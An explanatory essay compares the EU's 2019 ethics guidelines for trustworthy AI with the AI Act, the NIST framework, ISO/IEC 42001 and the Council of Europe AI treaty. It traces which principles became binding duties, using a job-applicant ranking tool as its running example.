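# What gets lost when AI ethics principles are translated into legal obligations

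## The Guidelines, the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

AI ethics principles are general statements of how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence, such as that it should treat people fairly or that a human should be able to overrule it. Between 2018 and 2020, governments, companies and expert groups published hundreds of documents setting out such principles, hardly any of them binding. Legislators and standards bodies then took up parts of them. The European Union passed a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024. NIST, a United States agency, issued a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and the international standards organisations wrote ISO/IEC 42001, a standard against which companies can seek certification. In the process, some principles lost their force or part of their meaning, and the new rules added duties that no ethics document had contained.

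The ethics documents shared a vocabulary. For *Mapping AI Ethics*, Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024) took 730 documents from earlier surveys and repositories and kept the 436 that were accessible, in English, about AI ethics, and prescriptive but not binding. Forms of the word "ethics" occur in 81.6% of the 436, forms of "fair" in about 72% and forms of "explain" in about 67%. A keyword search by theme found trust in 279 documents and transparency in 257, but freedom and autonomy in only 25. These counts depend heavily on the keywords, and the theme of justice and fairness matched only 78 documents even though forms of "fair" are so common. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Jessica Fjeld and colleagues coded 36 documents by hand and found fairness in all of them and human control of technology in 69%. Shared words are weak evidence of shared meaning,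 because Gornet and colleagues found that technical, regulatory and business documents use quite different language around the same terms.

The texts that followed can be compared through one example, a software company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants. The tool reads CVs, scores each one against the vacancy and gives the employer a ranked list. The employer interviews the top twenty applicants, and the one in three-hundredth place hears nothing more. The texts differ on what that applicant can expect from the employer and the software company.

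### The Guidelines

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. Smuha, who coordinated the group's work, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that its tasks were to write ethics guidelines and to recommend policy and investment. The final *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (European Commission, 2019; "the Guidelines") are dated 8 April 2019, after a first draft drew more than 500 comments. The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, but left lawfulness to existing law and wrote about the other two.

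The Guidelines derive four principles from the fundamental rights in the EU treaties and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and then derive requirements from those principles. Respect for human autonomy rests on the rights to dignity and liberty. People who deal with an AI system must keep control over their own decisions, so nobody should build a system to manipulate or coerce them. Prevention of harm rests on the right to physical and mental integrity. Fairness rests on the rights to non-discrimination, solidarity and justice. Its substantive side concerns outcomes (freedom from unfair bias, a just spread of benefits and costs), and its procedural side concerns the chance to contest a decision and obtain redress. Explicability requires those who run a system to be open about its purpose and abilities and, as far as possible, to explain its decisions to the people affected. The Guidelines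 tie it to the right to an effective remedy, since people can hardly contest a decision if they cannot learn the grounds for it.

The seven requirements turn these principles into things that a developer can work on:

- Human agency and oversight follows from autonomy. People should be able to make informed decisions, and someone should supervise the system.
- Technical robustness and safety follows from prevention of harm and covers accuracy, reliability, security and a fallback plan.
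- Privacy and data governance also follows from prevention of harm. It includes the quality of the data as well as their protection.
- Transparency follows from explicability. It includes explanations suited to the person who receives them.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness follows from fairness, and extends to access for disabled people and the involvement of those whom the system affects.
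- Societal and environmental well-being draws on both fairness and prevention of harm, and counts future generations and other living beings among those who matter.
- Accountability follows from the procedural side of fairness: audits, clear responsibility, accessible redress.

The experts described each requirement as connected to a principle but did not claim to have deduced it from that principle. They also accepted that the principles can conflict, as when predictive policing prevents some harm but restricts liberty, and they offered no fixed rule for such cases. Legislators have to settle these conflicts or delegate the decision.

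The Guidelines address everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI, and they apply to all AI systems regardless of risk. For the ranking tool, this means that the applicant should get an explanation she can follow and a way to seek redress, the software should work for applicants with disabilities, and the company should consult the people its tool will rank. The Guidelines carry no penalty for a company that does none of this. In July 2020 the expert group added a checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which developers and deployers can use to assess themselves, but no authority reviews their answers.

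### The AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the European Parliament and the Council of member-state governments adopted it, and the EU's Official Journal published it on 12 July 2024. As an EU regulation, it binds companies directly in every member state. It is also market law, since Article 1 opens with the aim of improving the EU's internal market and most of the Act rests on the power to harmonise national rules so that goods and services can move freely. Its duties therefore fall mainly on businesses and public bodies that sell or use AI systems.

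Most of those duties fall on the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in the course of its work. In the example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that built its own ranking tool for its own use would be both. The applicant is neither, but comes under the Act as an "affected person".

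How much a provider must do depends on the system's risk category. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, distinguishes four: unacceptable risk, where the Act prohibits the system; high risk; limited risk, with some transparency duties; and minimal risk, with almost none. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes education, credit scoring, policing and employment. The employment uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Annex III has an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task, but it does not cover systems that profile individuals, such as tools that score people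 on their CVs.

The provider of a high-risk system must meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If the provider ignores these requirements once they apply, national authorities can order the system off the market and fine the provider up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts.

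Not every sentence of the Act has this force. An EU regulation opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the legislators give their reasons, and the articles follow. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but the EU's Court of Justice has long held that a recital has no binding force of its own. It therefore matters a good deal whether a principle appears in a recital or an article. Under Recital 7 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the rules for high-risk systems "should also take into account" the Guidelines, and Recital 8 credits the Act with protecting ethical principles. Recital 27 lists all seven of the Guidelines' requirements and describes them as non-binding. Among the articles, the Guidelines appear in Article 95, which concerns voluntary codes of conduct. An applicant cannot base a complaint on any of these passages alone.

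### When the AI Act's parts apply

The legislators changed the timetable in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI". According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's notice, this amendment bears the date 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives these dates of application:

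- 2 February 2025: the definitions and general provisions, and the original list of prohibited practices.
- 2 August 2025: the rules for general-purpose AI models (models, such as large language models, that can serve many purposes), the governance bodies, and penalties other than fines on providers of those models.
- 2 August 2026: everything without a date of its own, including most of the transparency duties in Article 50.
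- 2 December 2026: the prohibitions that the 2026 amendment added. Generators of synthetic text, images, audio or video that were on the market before August 2026 must also comply with Article 50(2) by this date.
- 2 December 2027: the requirements for high-risk systems on the Annex III list, hiring tools among them.
- 2 August 2028: the requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products.

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment among the areas the delay affects. Under the 2024 text, the software company would have had to comply from August 2026, but it now has sixteen more months. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the late arrival of harmonised standards as one reason for the delay. These are European technical standards, and anyone who follows them is presumed to comply.

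Under Article 111, the sixteen-month delay can have effects that last beyond those months. If a system is already on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, they cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the company launches its ranking tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design, it can go on selling the tool to private employers without meeting Articles 9 to 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

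### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 at the direction of Congress. It is meant for organisations in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. The framework names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and groups its recommended actions under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Using the framework is voluntary, though a customer may require it in a contract.

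The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose members are national standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management system standard that governs how an organisation runs its AI work, including its policies, division of responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, and internal audits. An annex lists 38 controls, or specific measures. The organisation selects the ones it needs and must give reasons for leaving any out. Independent auditors can certify the organisation. The software company could therefore hold a certificate that its management system meets the standard, but the certificate would not cover the ranking tool itself. If the company had no certificate, it would lose at most some business.

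### Matching one text with another

Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), treats ethics charters, the AI Act and technical standards as three layers that should complement one another, but finds that moving from one to the next is far from straightforward. Organisations that have to work with several texts often rely on a crosswalk, a table that matches the items of one framework with those of another. A company that already documents its security testing for one framework can use the crosswalk to see where the same records might serve for a second.

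However, entries matched in a crosswalk often share only their wording. NIST's *Crosswalk*, a draft that compares the seven NIST characteristics with the AI Act as first proposed and three other documents, pairs "Privacy-Enhanced" with the phrase "privacy-preserving measures". That phrase comes from Article 10(5) of the proposed Act, which allowed providers to process sensitive personal data to detect bias if they took such measures. A reader of the table would not guess that the phrase was part of a permission to use more personal data, with safeguards.

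A matching term also doesn't show who owes what to whom. "Transparency" appears in both the Guidelines and the title of Article 13 of the AI Act. Under the Guidelines, a job applicant should receive an explanation in terms that suit her, whereas Article 13 requires the software company to give information to the employer. A crosswalk that pairs the two matches the word correctly but doesn't show that Article 13 leaves out the duty to the applicant. It would also present a binding article and a voluntary recommendation as equals.

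Comparing principles with obligations by content and force can produce four outcomes. A principle is carried over where a binding obligation has essentially the same content and protects the same people. It is narrowed where an obligation covers only part of its meaning, or fewer systems or people. It is left voluntary where the legislators mention it but only encourage organisations to act on it. Finally, an obligation may have no source in ethics. For example, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before selling a high-risk system there, and no principle in the Guidelines leads to that duty.

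Every requirement is narrowed in scope, because the Guidelines apply to all AI and Articles 9 to 15 apply only to high-risk systems. The comparison is more informative within the high-risk category, where the law is most demanding. Even there, the law can treat parts of one requirement differently. One example is "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". Making the ranking tool accessible to disabled people became a duty of the provider under Article 16. Avoiding bias became mostly a duty to examine the data. Involving affected people in the design became a possible subject for voluntary codes under Article 95.

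The AI Act also leaves other laws in place, including EU data protection law (Article 2) and employment and labour law (Recital 9), so an applicant who suspects discrimination or misuse of her data can invoke other statutes. Translation loss, the part of a principle's meaning or force that no obligation carries, is therefore smaller than a gap in the AI Act alone would suggest.

The table below matches the seven requirements with their nearest counterparts. Control numbers refer to Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001.

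| Requirement in the Guidelines | AI Act article | NIST characteristic | ISO/IEC 42001 control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 (oversight by design); 26 (deployer assigns competent people) | None | No control of that name; nearest is A.9.3 (objectives for responsible use) |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9 (risk management); 15 (accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity) | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | A.6.2.4 (verification and validation); A.6.2.6 (operation and monitoring) |
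| Privacy and data governance | 10 (data governance); data protection law covers privacy itself | Privacy-enhanced | A.7.2 to A.7.6 (data for AI systems) |
| Transparency | 12 (logs); 13 (information for deployers); 50 (notice to the public); 86 (explanation of decisions) | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | A.6.2.8 (event logs); A.8.2 (information for users) |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 (bias in data); 16 (accessibility) | Fair, with harmful bias managed | A.5.4 (impact on individuals and groups); A.7.4 (data quality) |
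| Societal and environmental well-being | None in 9 to 15; 95 (voluntary codes) | None | A.5.5 (societal impact) |
| Accountability | 17 (quality management); 72 (monitoring after sale); 85 (complaints) | Accountable and transparent | A.3.2 (roles); A.3.3 (reporting of concerns); A.10.2 (allocating responsibilities) |

The table has the usual weaknesses of a crosswalk, and its empty cells need to be read as carefully as its full ones. "None" in the NIST column means that no NIST characteristic has that name. The actions NIST recommends elsewhere in the framework include processes for human oversight and an assessment of environmental impact.

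Ferrario writes that the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act implement the seven requirements of the Guidelines, a claim that is easy to find in the literature. The AI Act column supports this fairly well for oversight and robustness, and in part for data governance, transparency and fairness. No article in that range covers societal and environmental well-being. The main provisions on accountability lie outside it, and those on complaints and explanations, which an applicant could use herself, come much later in the Act. Ferrario also observes that Article 13 deals with explainability, accuracy and human oversight together, so even where the Act implements the Guidelines, its articles do not match the requirements one to one.

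## The European Parliament's attempt to make the principles binding on all AI

While the AI Act was still a proposal, the European Parliament tried to put the Guidelines' requirements into an article that would have covered every AI system, whatever its risk. On 14 June 2023 it adopted its amendments to the Commission's text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Union's record of the procedure. The vote set Parliament's position for negotiations with the Council of member-state governments. Amendment 213 added Article 4a, headed "General principles applicable to all AI systems".

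### The clause of June 2023

The adopted text, which the European Parliament (2024) published in the Official Journal the following January, requires "all operators" to "make their best efforts" to develop and use AI systems in accordance with six principles. Operators are providers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, so the duty covers almost every business that handles an AI system from development to use. It also covers foundation models, a category that the final Act replaced with the broadly similar one of general-purpose AI models.

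The six principles are the first six of the Guidelines' seven requirements, in the same order and under almost the same names. The clause omits the seventh, accountability, without explanation. Parliament may have thought that the supervisory authorities and fines elsewhere in the Act covered it. But the Guidelines included accessible redress under accountability, so the omission removed the principle that would have been most useful to a rejected job applicant.

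Each principle has a one-sentence definition, and several definitions are narrower than the Guidelines. The fairness principle required operators to avoid "discriminatory impacts and unfair biases that are prohibited by Union or national law", whereas the Guidelines cover unfair bias whether or not a statute forbids it. If the ranking tool marks down graduates of little-known universities, that may be unfair without breaking any discrimination law, and the clause would not have covered it. The privacy principle required compliance with existing data protection rules, which already bound operators. By contrast, the definition of well-being is very broad. It required operators to develop and use AI so as to benefit "all human beings" and to monitor its long-term effects on the individual, society and democracy.

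In law, "best efforts" describes a duty to try rather than a duty to achieve a result. A provider that had seriously tested for bias and still sold a biased system would have complied. An authority would have had to prove a lack of effort, mostly from the provider's own records, and the Act requires detailed records only for high-risk systems.

The second paragraph of the clause weakened the duty further. For high-risk systems, providers and deployers would have satisfied the principles by meeting Articles 8 to 15 and the related obligations, so the company that sells the ranking tool would have owed nothing extra. For all other systems, operators could apply the principles through the Act's few transparency duties, technical standards or voluntary codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations under this Regulation".

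Courts could have read those last words in two ways. If they refer only to the standards and codes, then the standards and codes add no duties, and the duty of best efforts in the first paragraph survives. If they refer to the whole clause, hardly anything in it survives. For example, the Act leaves software that predicts which customers will cancel a subscription almost unregulated. Under the first reading, but not the second, an authority could have asked a company with such software what it had done about fairness, though the company could have answered by pointing to a voluntary code.

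The third paragraph had more practical promise. It would have required the Commission to include the principles in its requests to the European standards organisations, and those organisations to treat them as "outcome-based objectives" when writing harmonised standards for high-risk systems. Engineers work from standards far more often than from statutes, so the principles would have appeared in the documents they consult.

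Under Parliament's accompanying recital 9a, "AI systems should make best efforts" to respect the principles. This wording oddly assigns the effort to the software, while the article itself correctly assigns it to the operators.

### What the final Act kept

Negotiators dropped Article 4a in closed-door talks, and the recitals of the final Act contain no explanation. Parliament's neighbouring amendment on AI literacy, the knowledge staff need to use AI responsibly, became an article. What remained of the principles went into Recital 27, the non-binding list described in the previous section. The final text, as published by the Council of the EU, differs from Parliament's clause as follows.

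| | Proposed Article 4a (2023) | Recital 27 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Six, each with a definition | Seven, with no definition of accountability |
| Who should act | All operators | "All stakeholders", including industry, academia and civil society |
| What they should do | Make their "best efforts" to follow the principles | Take the principles into account "as appropriate" in voluntary practices and standards |
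| Standards organisations | Must use the principles as objectives for high-risk standards | Receive the same encouragement as everyone else |
| AI models | Providers comply through specific articles | The principles should shape design and use "when possible" |

Recital 27 attributes its definitions to the expert group, but it follows Parliament's clause almost word for word, with "shall be developed and used" changed to "are developed and used". It also keeps Parliament's limit on fairness, so anyone who relies on it for a summary of the Guidelines will wrongly conclude that the experts objected only to bias that is already illegal. The drafters thus moved the principles from the articles to a recital, in a narrower form than the Guidelines gave them.

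Article 95 requires the Commission's AI Office and the member states to encourage companies to draw up voluntary codes of conduct, whose suggested contents include the relevant elements of the Guidelines and environmental sustainability. A company can write its own code, but no company has to join one, and breaking a code does not breach the AI Act. Consumer law can give the codes some legal force. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, a trader misleads consumers if it advertises that a code binds it and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in that code. The directive protects only consumers, and only where the broken promise could influence what they buy. It therefore does not protect the employer who buys the ranking tool, because the employer is a business, or the applicant, who buys nothing.

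The 2026 amendment to the AI Act reused the number "Article 4a" for a different provision, which, as Cuatrecasas explains, allows sensitive personal data to be processed in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. Commentary on "Article 4a" from 2023 and 2024 usually refers to Parliament's clause. The amendment did not revive that clause, and *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an analysis from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, describes the Act's risk-based approach as intact.

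### Measuring the distance between recitals and articles

The Act puts its principles in the recitals and its duties in the articles, so one would expect the two parts to read differently. Albayrakoglu and Aydin (2026), in *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics and the European Union*, tried to measure the difference. They took the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entries on three families of moral theory: virtue ethics, which starts from a person's character; deontological ethics, which starts from duties that hold even when breaking them would do more good; and consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. They edited the entries by hand under twelve rules to reduce overlap, for instance by cutting passages in one entry that discuss another theory. They divided the Act into its preamble (180 recitals, 883 sentences) and its provisions (1,652 sentences).

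Eight text encoders did the comparison. An encoder is a small language model, in this case with between about 12 and 110 million parameters, that converts a sentence into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Sentences with related meanings receive vectors that point in similar directions. Averaging the vectors of all sentences in a document gives its centroid *c*, and the main measure of similarity between documents A and B is the cosine of the angle between their centroids:

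similarity(A, B) = (c_A · c_B) / (‖c_A‖ ‖c_B‖)

A score of 1 means the two centroids point the same way. Raw scores from different encoders are not comparable, so Albayrakoglu and Aydin compared rankings. Deontological ethics ranked first for both the Act's preamble and its provisions in all eight encoders. The preamble scored closer than the provisions to all three theories, in every encoder and under two finer-grained ways of comparing the texts.

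The differences between the preamble and the provisions are mostly small. In SBERT, one of the larger encoders, similarity to consequentialism is 0.361 for the preamble and 0.323 for the provisions, and similarity to deontological ethics is 0.440 and 0.432. DistilBERT has the widest average gap, 0.137, but its developers now advise against using this version because of its quality. In all eight encoders, the drop from preamble to provisions is smallest for deontological ethics. That would make sense if the provisions keep the language of duty and lose more of the language of character and consequences.

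The agreement of eight encoders is decent evidence that the Act's recitals and articles use different language, but much weaker evidence that ethical content was lost between them. Recitals give reasons in continuous prose, while many articles deal with procedure, deadlines and the appointment of authorities. The recitals of a law on fishing quotas might also be closer in language to a philosophy encyclopedia than its articles are. Albayrakoglu and Aydin did not compare the Act with other legislation, though they recommend doing so. They claim only an association between texts and do not infer which influenced which. Their source texts are also accounts of general moral theory, so the scores do not measure distance from the Guidelines.

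Text similarity is also poorly suited to detecting legal force. Recital 27 repeats most of the definitions in Parliament's clause, so an encoder would very probably place the two texts close together, even though the recital binds nobody and the clause would have bound operators at least to make an effort. The method can help locate passages on the same subject, but a lawyer still has to read them to determine whether they create a duty, for whom, and with what penalty.

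### Should ethics become law?

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher of technology, made the best-known case for doubting principles without enforcement in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). He argued that AI ethics had borrowed its principles from medical ethics, but that AI development lacks what makes them work in medicine. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe the patient duties of loyalty, while software developers usually owe loyalty to an employer. Doctors also have a long professional tradition, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and regulators who can bar them from practice. Mittelstadt warned that agreement on words such as "fairness" can hide deep disagreement about what they require.

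In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), Thilo Hagendorff compared 22 guidelines and similarly concluded that ethics lacks mechanisms to enforce its own claims. He cited an experiment by Andrew McNamara and colleagues (2018), who gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios involving ethical decisions. Some participants had first seen the code of ethics from the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body for computing. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of the others.

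This is a good argument against relying on documents like the Guidelines alone, but a less convincing one for Parliament's clause. The experiment tested whether reading a code changes people's answers to hypothetical cases, not what a legal duty would do. Neither critic proposed enacting the principles wholesale. Mittelstadt suggested, among other things, licensing the developers of high-risk AI, as states license doctors. Hagendorff, as Albayrakoglu and Aydin note, wanted to add an ethics of character, because principles do not address the dispositions of the people who build the systems. Mittelstadt found professional bodies, methods and sanctions missing, and a "best efforts" clause that disclaimed new obligations would have supplied very little of these.

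Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information and a member of the expert group that wrote the Guidelines, divides the work between law and ethics differently. In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018), he uses "hard ethics" for the moral reasoning with which people make, criticise and change laws. "Soft ethics" covers the same values but concerns what an organisation that already complies with the law should do beyond it. On this view, a principle left out of the statute can still guide what organisations do. The law may permit the company to reject the three-hundredth applicant without a word, but soft ethics gives it reasons to write to her anyway. Legislators cannot foresee every such case, and a company that has to document each considerate act for an inspector may soon do only what the form requires.

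Floridi, however, says soft ethics works only where the law is already reasonably good, and he had the EU in mind. The AI Act arguably meets that condition for high-risk systems. For minimal-risk systems, most of the legal protection comes from other laws, on data protection, consumers and discrimination, and voluntary ethics has to cover the rest. A company that spends money on voluntary ethics may lose business to one that does not. The theory also leaves open how much the law should require. Parliament faced that question in 2023, and in Floridi's terms it was a question of hard ethics.

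A third position is that enforcement matters but authorities cannot fairly enforce principles as broad as these. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that rules fail as law if people cannot understand or obey them. No company could show that its software benefits all human beings. If national authorities could fine companies on such grounds, each would have to invent its own test, but the AI Act is partly meant to stop rules diverging between member states. Small firms would suffer most, since they can least afford lawyers to guess what an authority will decide.

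EU data protection law is the strongest counterexample. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation sets out principles that require anyone who processes personal data, at any level of risk, to do so fairly and transparently. The maximum fine for breaking them is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities enforce these principles, as when Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok 345 million euros in September 2023, partly because pop-ups that steered children towards public settings breached the fairness principle. The word "fairly" is no more precise in the Regulation than in the Guidelines, but decades of decisions and guidance have made its meaning more specific. Article 5 also includes accountability, as a duty to be able to demonstrate compliance.

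The comparison suggests that the vagueness objection is stronger against some principles than others. Authorities could have built on existing practice for transparency, fairness and privacy, but for well-being they would have started almost from nothing. Parliament put all six principles into one clause with the same weak duty, so it gave up a stronger duty on the clearer principles in order to include the vaguer ones. A shorter list with a stronger duty would have been easier to defend against Fuller's objection and more useful to the people Mittelstadt worries about.

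### A treaty made of principles

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, did put general principles into binding form. Its Framework Convention on AI, adopted on 17 May 2024, is the first binding treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Marcu, 2024, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*). *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) lists its principles as human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, non-discrimination, data protection, reliability and risk management. The list includes accountability, which Parliament's clause left out, but has no separate entry for societal and environmental well-being.

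The treaty binds states, and each state decides how to apply the principles in its own legal system. It applies fully to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other companies, a state can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles, while Ukraine chose other measures.

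The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified the convention, in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). According to the Council of Europe, the convention enters into force a little over three months after five parties, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three. Even if four more parties, three of them member states, had ratified in December 2026, the treaty could not have applied before April 2027.

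The Council of Europe's AI treaty is less precise because it needed wide agreement. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, attributed the "general and abstract provisions" to the need to accommodate different legal and political traditions, according to *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group. The Assembly wanted private actors fully in scope, a position it had held since 2020, and narrower exceptions for national security. Stoyanova's review of the negotiation documents shows that the drafters lowered the concrete level of protection as talks went on. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the treaty is meant to apply its parties' existing human rights obligations to AI.

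Stoyanova still sees a use for the principles in interpreting human rights standards. If someone complains to the European Court of Human Rights about a public authority's use of AI, the judges could draw on the principles when deciding what an existing right requires. EU judges can use recitals in a similar way, but in both cases the applicant first needs a binding right that the principle can help interpret.

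The treaty adds little inside the EU for a job applicant whom a private employer's software has ranked 300th. The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to companies through the AI Act, and that other EU law may contribute. She would therefore have to rely mainly on the Act, whose articles no longer include general principles for all AI. An applicant in Norway might eventually do better, because Norway promised to apply the principles to private actors without naming a statute, but it has not yet ratified the treaty.

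## Societal and environmental well-being

Parliament's 2023 clause defined well-being more broadly than any of its other five principles, but the final AI Act contains no requirement on it for high-risk systems. The Guidelines divide well-being into three parts. The first is sustainable and environmentally friendly AI. The people who build and run a system should examine its use of energy and other resources, particularly during training, choose less harmful options, and consider the whole supply chain. The second is social impact, meaning how constant contact with AI at school, at work, in care and in entertainment affects people's relationships, attachments and social skills. The third is the effect on institutions, democracy and society at large, especially elections. The expert group's 2020 checklist added effects on work, including whether a system could de-skill the workforce.

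Under the Guidelines, the software company should consider how much electricity it uses to train and run the ranking tool, and how working life would change if many employers bought it. Recruiters may lose the skill of reading a CV, and applicants may start writing for the software. An applicant the tool ranks low at one company will probably rank low at every company that uses it.

### What the AI Act contains

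Well-being does appear in the AI Act, in provisions with very different force.

| Provision | Content | Who must act | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | Names democracy and environmental protection among the interests the Act protects | Nobody | Guides interpretation |
| Articles 3(49) and 73 | Serious harm to the environment counts as a "serious incident" | Providers of high-risk systems, by reporting it | Binding, after the harm |
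| Article 53 and Annex XI | Energy consumption in a model's technical documentation | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Binding; authorities see the figure on request |
| Article 40(2) | Request for standards on energy and resource use | The Commission | Binds the Commission; companies may ignore the standards |
| Article 95(2) | Codes of conduct on environmental sustainability | The AI Office and member states, by facilitating codes | Voluntary for companies |
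| Annex III, point 8 | Systems meant to influence elections or voters are high-risk | Providers and deployers | Binding, but through the general high-risk requirements |
| Article 55 | Systemic risks, including those to society as a whole | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Binding |
| Articles 46 and 59 | Environmental protection as a ground for exceptions | Nobody | Permits faster market entry or reuse of personal data |

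Article 1 of the EU AI Act states the law's purpose and places no duties on providers, but a lawyer could use it to argue that Article 9 covers environmental harm. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and Article 1 lists environmental protection among the rights in the EU's Charter. Recital 48 adds that this right should count in assessing how severe a harm is.

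The argument has weaknesses. The Charter's article on the environment addresses the EU's own policies, so it gives individuals little to invoke. Parliament's 2023 text expressly named the environment and democracy in Article 9, but the negotiators removed both. No court has settled the question. Even if the argument succeeded, it would concern the risks a system poses when people use it as intended, and sorting CVs poses hardly any risk to the environment.

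Providers of high-risk systems must report environmental harm as a serious incident only when it results from "an incident or malfunctioning". SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, describes the obligation more broadly, saying that these providers must account for and report direct or indirect environmental harm. If a system that controls valves in a chemical plant fails and waste reaches a river, the provider must report it, but the duty does not cover the heavy electricity use of a system that works as designed.

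The rule on general-purpose models is the only one that requires a company to record energy use. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Energy and resource efficiency* that providers must include the model's energy consumption in their technical documentation, and may estimate it from the computing resources used if they do not know the figure. They do not have to publish the figure or reduce it, but the AI Office can demand the documentation, and a provider that fails to comply risks a fine as high as those for breaking the rules on high-risk systems. The Green Software Foundation, an industry body for low-carbon software, notes that models launched before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

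Annex XI also leaves unclear which energy use counts. It lists energy consumption among the information about a model's development, which suggests that it covers training but not inference, the computation a model performs each time someone uses it. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), a legal analysis, proposes a reading that would include inference. It also criticises the Act for ignoring indirect emissions, which result from what people do with AI. For example, an oil company that uses AI to find new fields has no obligations under the Act for emissions from the fuel it then sells.

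Under Article 40(2), the Commission must ask the European standards organisations for documents on reducing the energy and resource consumption of high-risk systems and on developing general-purpose models efficiently. Osborne Clarke noted that it was unclear whether the 2026 amendment replaced the whole paragraph or only part of it. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, shows that the amendment only adds a subparagraph, so the requirement to request these documents remains in force.

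These standards would still have little legal effect on a provider of a high-risk system. Companies follow harmonised standards mainly for the presumption of compliance, and Articles 9 to 15 contain no energy requirement that it could apply to. The Bundesnetzagentur says the organisations have not yet delivered the standards, so the detailed rules for documenting energy efficiency remain undefined.

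Codes of conduct are the last route. *Article 95* of the EU AI Act suggests that they cover energy-efficient programming and the efficient design, training and use of AI, with clear objectives and progress indicators. They can also cover high-risk systems, so the software company could join one. However, White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, an undated law firm note, reports that nobody had yet created such a code.

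### What the software company must do

The company has no obligations specific to energy use. It must record the computing resources it used to develop, train and test the tool (Annex IV), and tell employers what computing resources the tool needs (Article 13). It could easily use these figures to make a rough estimate of electricity use, but no article requires it to. If it built the tool on another firm's large language model, that firm must document the model's energy use for the authorities, but doesn't have to share this information with companies building on its model.

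Negotiators considered a stronger rule in Parliament's 2023 amendments, which would have required companies to build high-risk systems that could log their energy consumption and make it possible to calculate their environmental impact over their life cycle. The final Article 12 requires logs, but for tracing risks and monitoring how the system operates.

The company must consider risks to the health, safety and fundamental rights of the people its tool affects, including discrimination. It need not consider how the tool affects the recruiter's profession or a labour market in which most employers use the same software. The employer must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them, and must tell staff and their representatives before using one on staff, for example to rank them for promotion. Neither duty requires the employer to assess or change anything.

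### Counting the links

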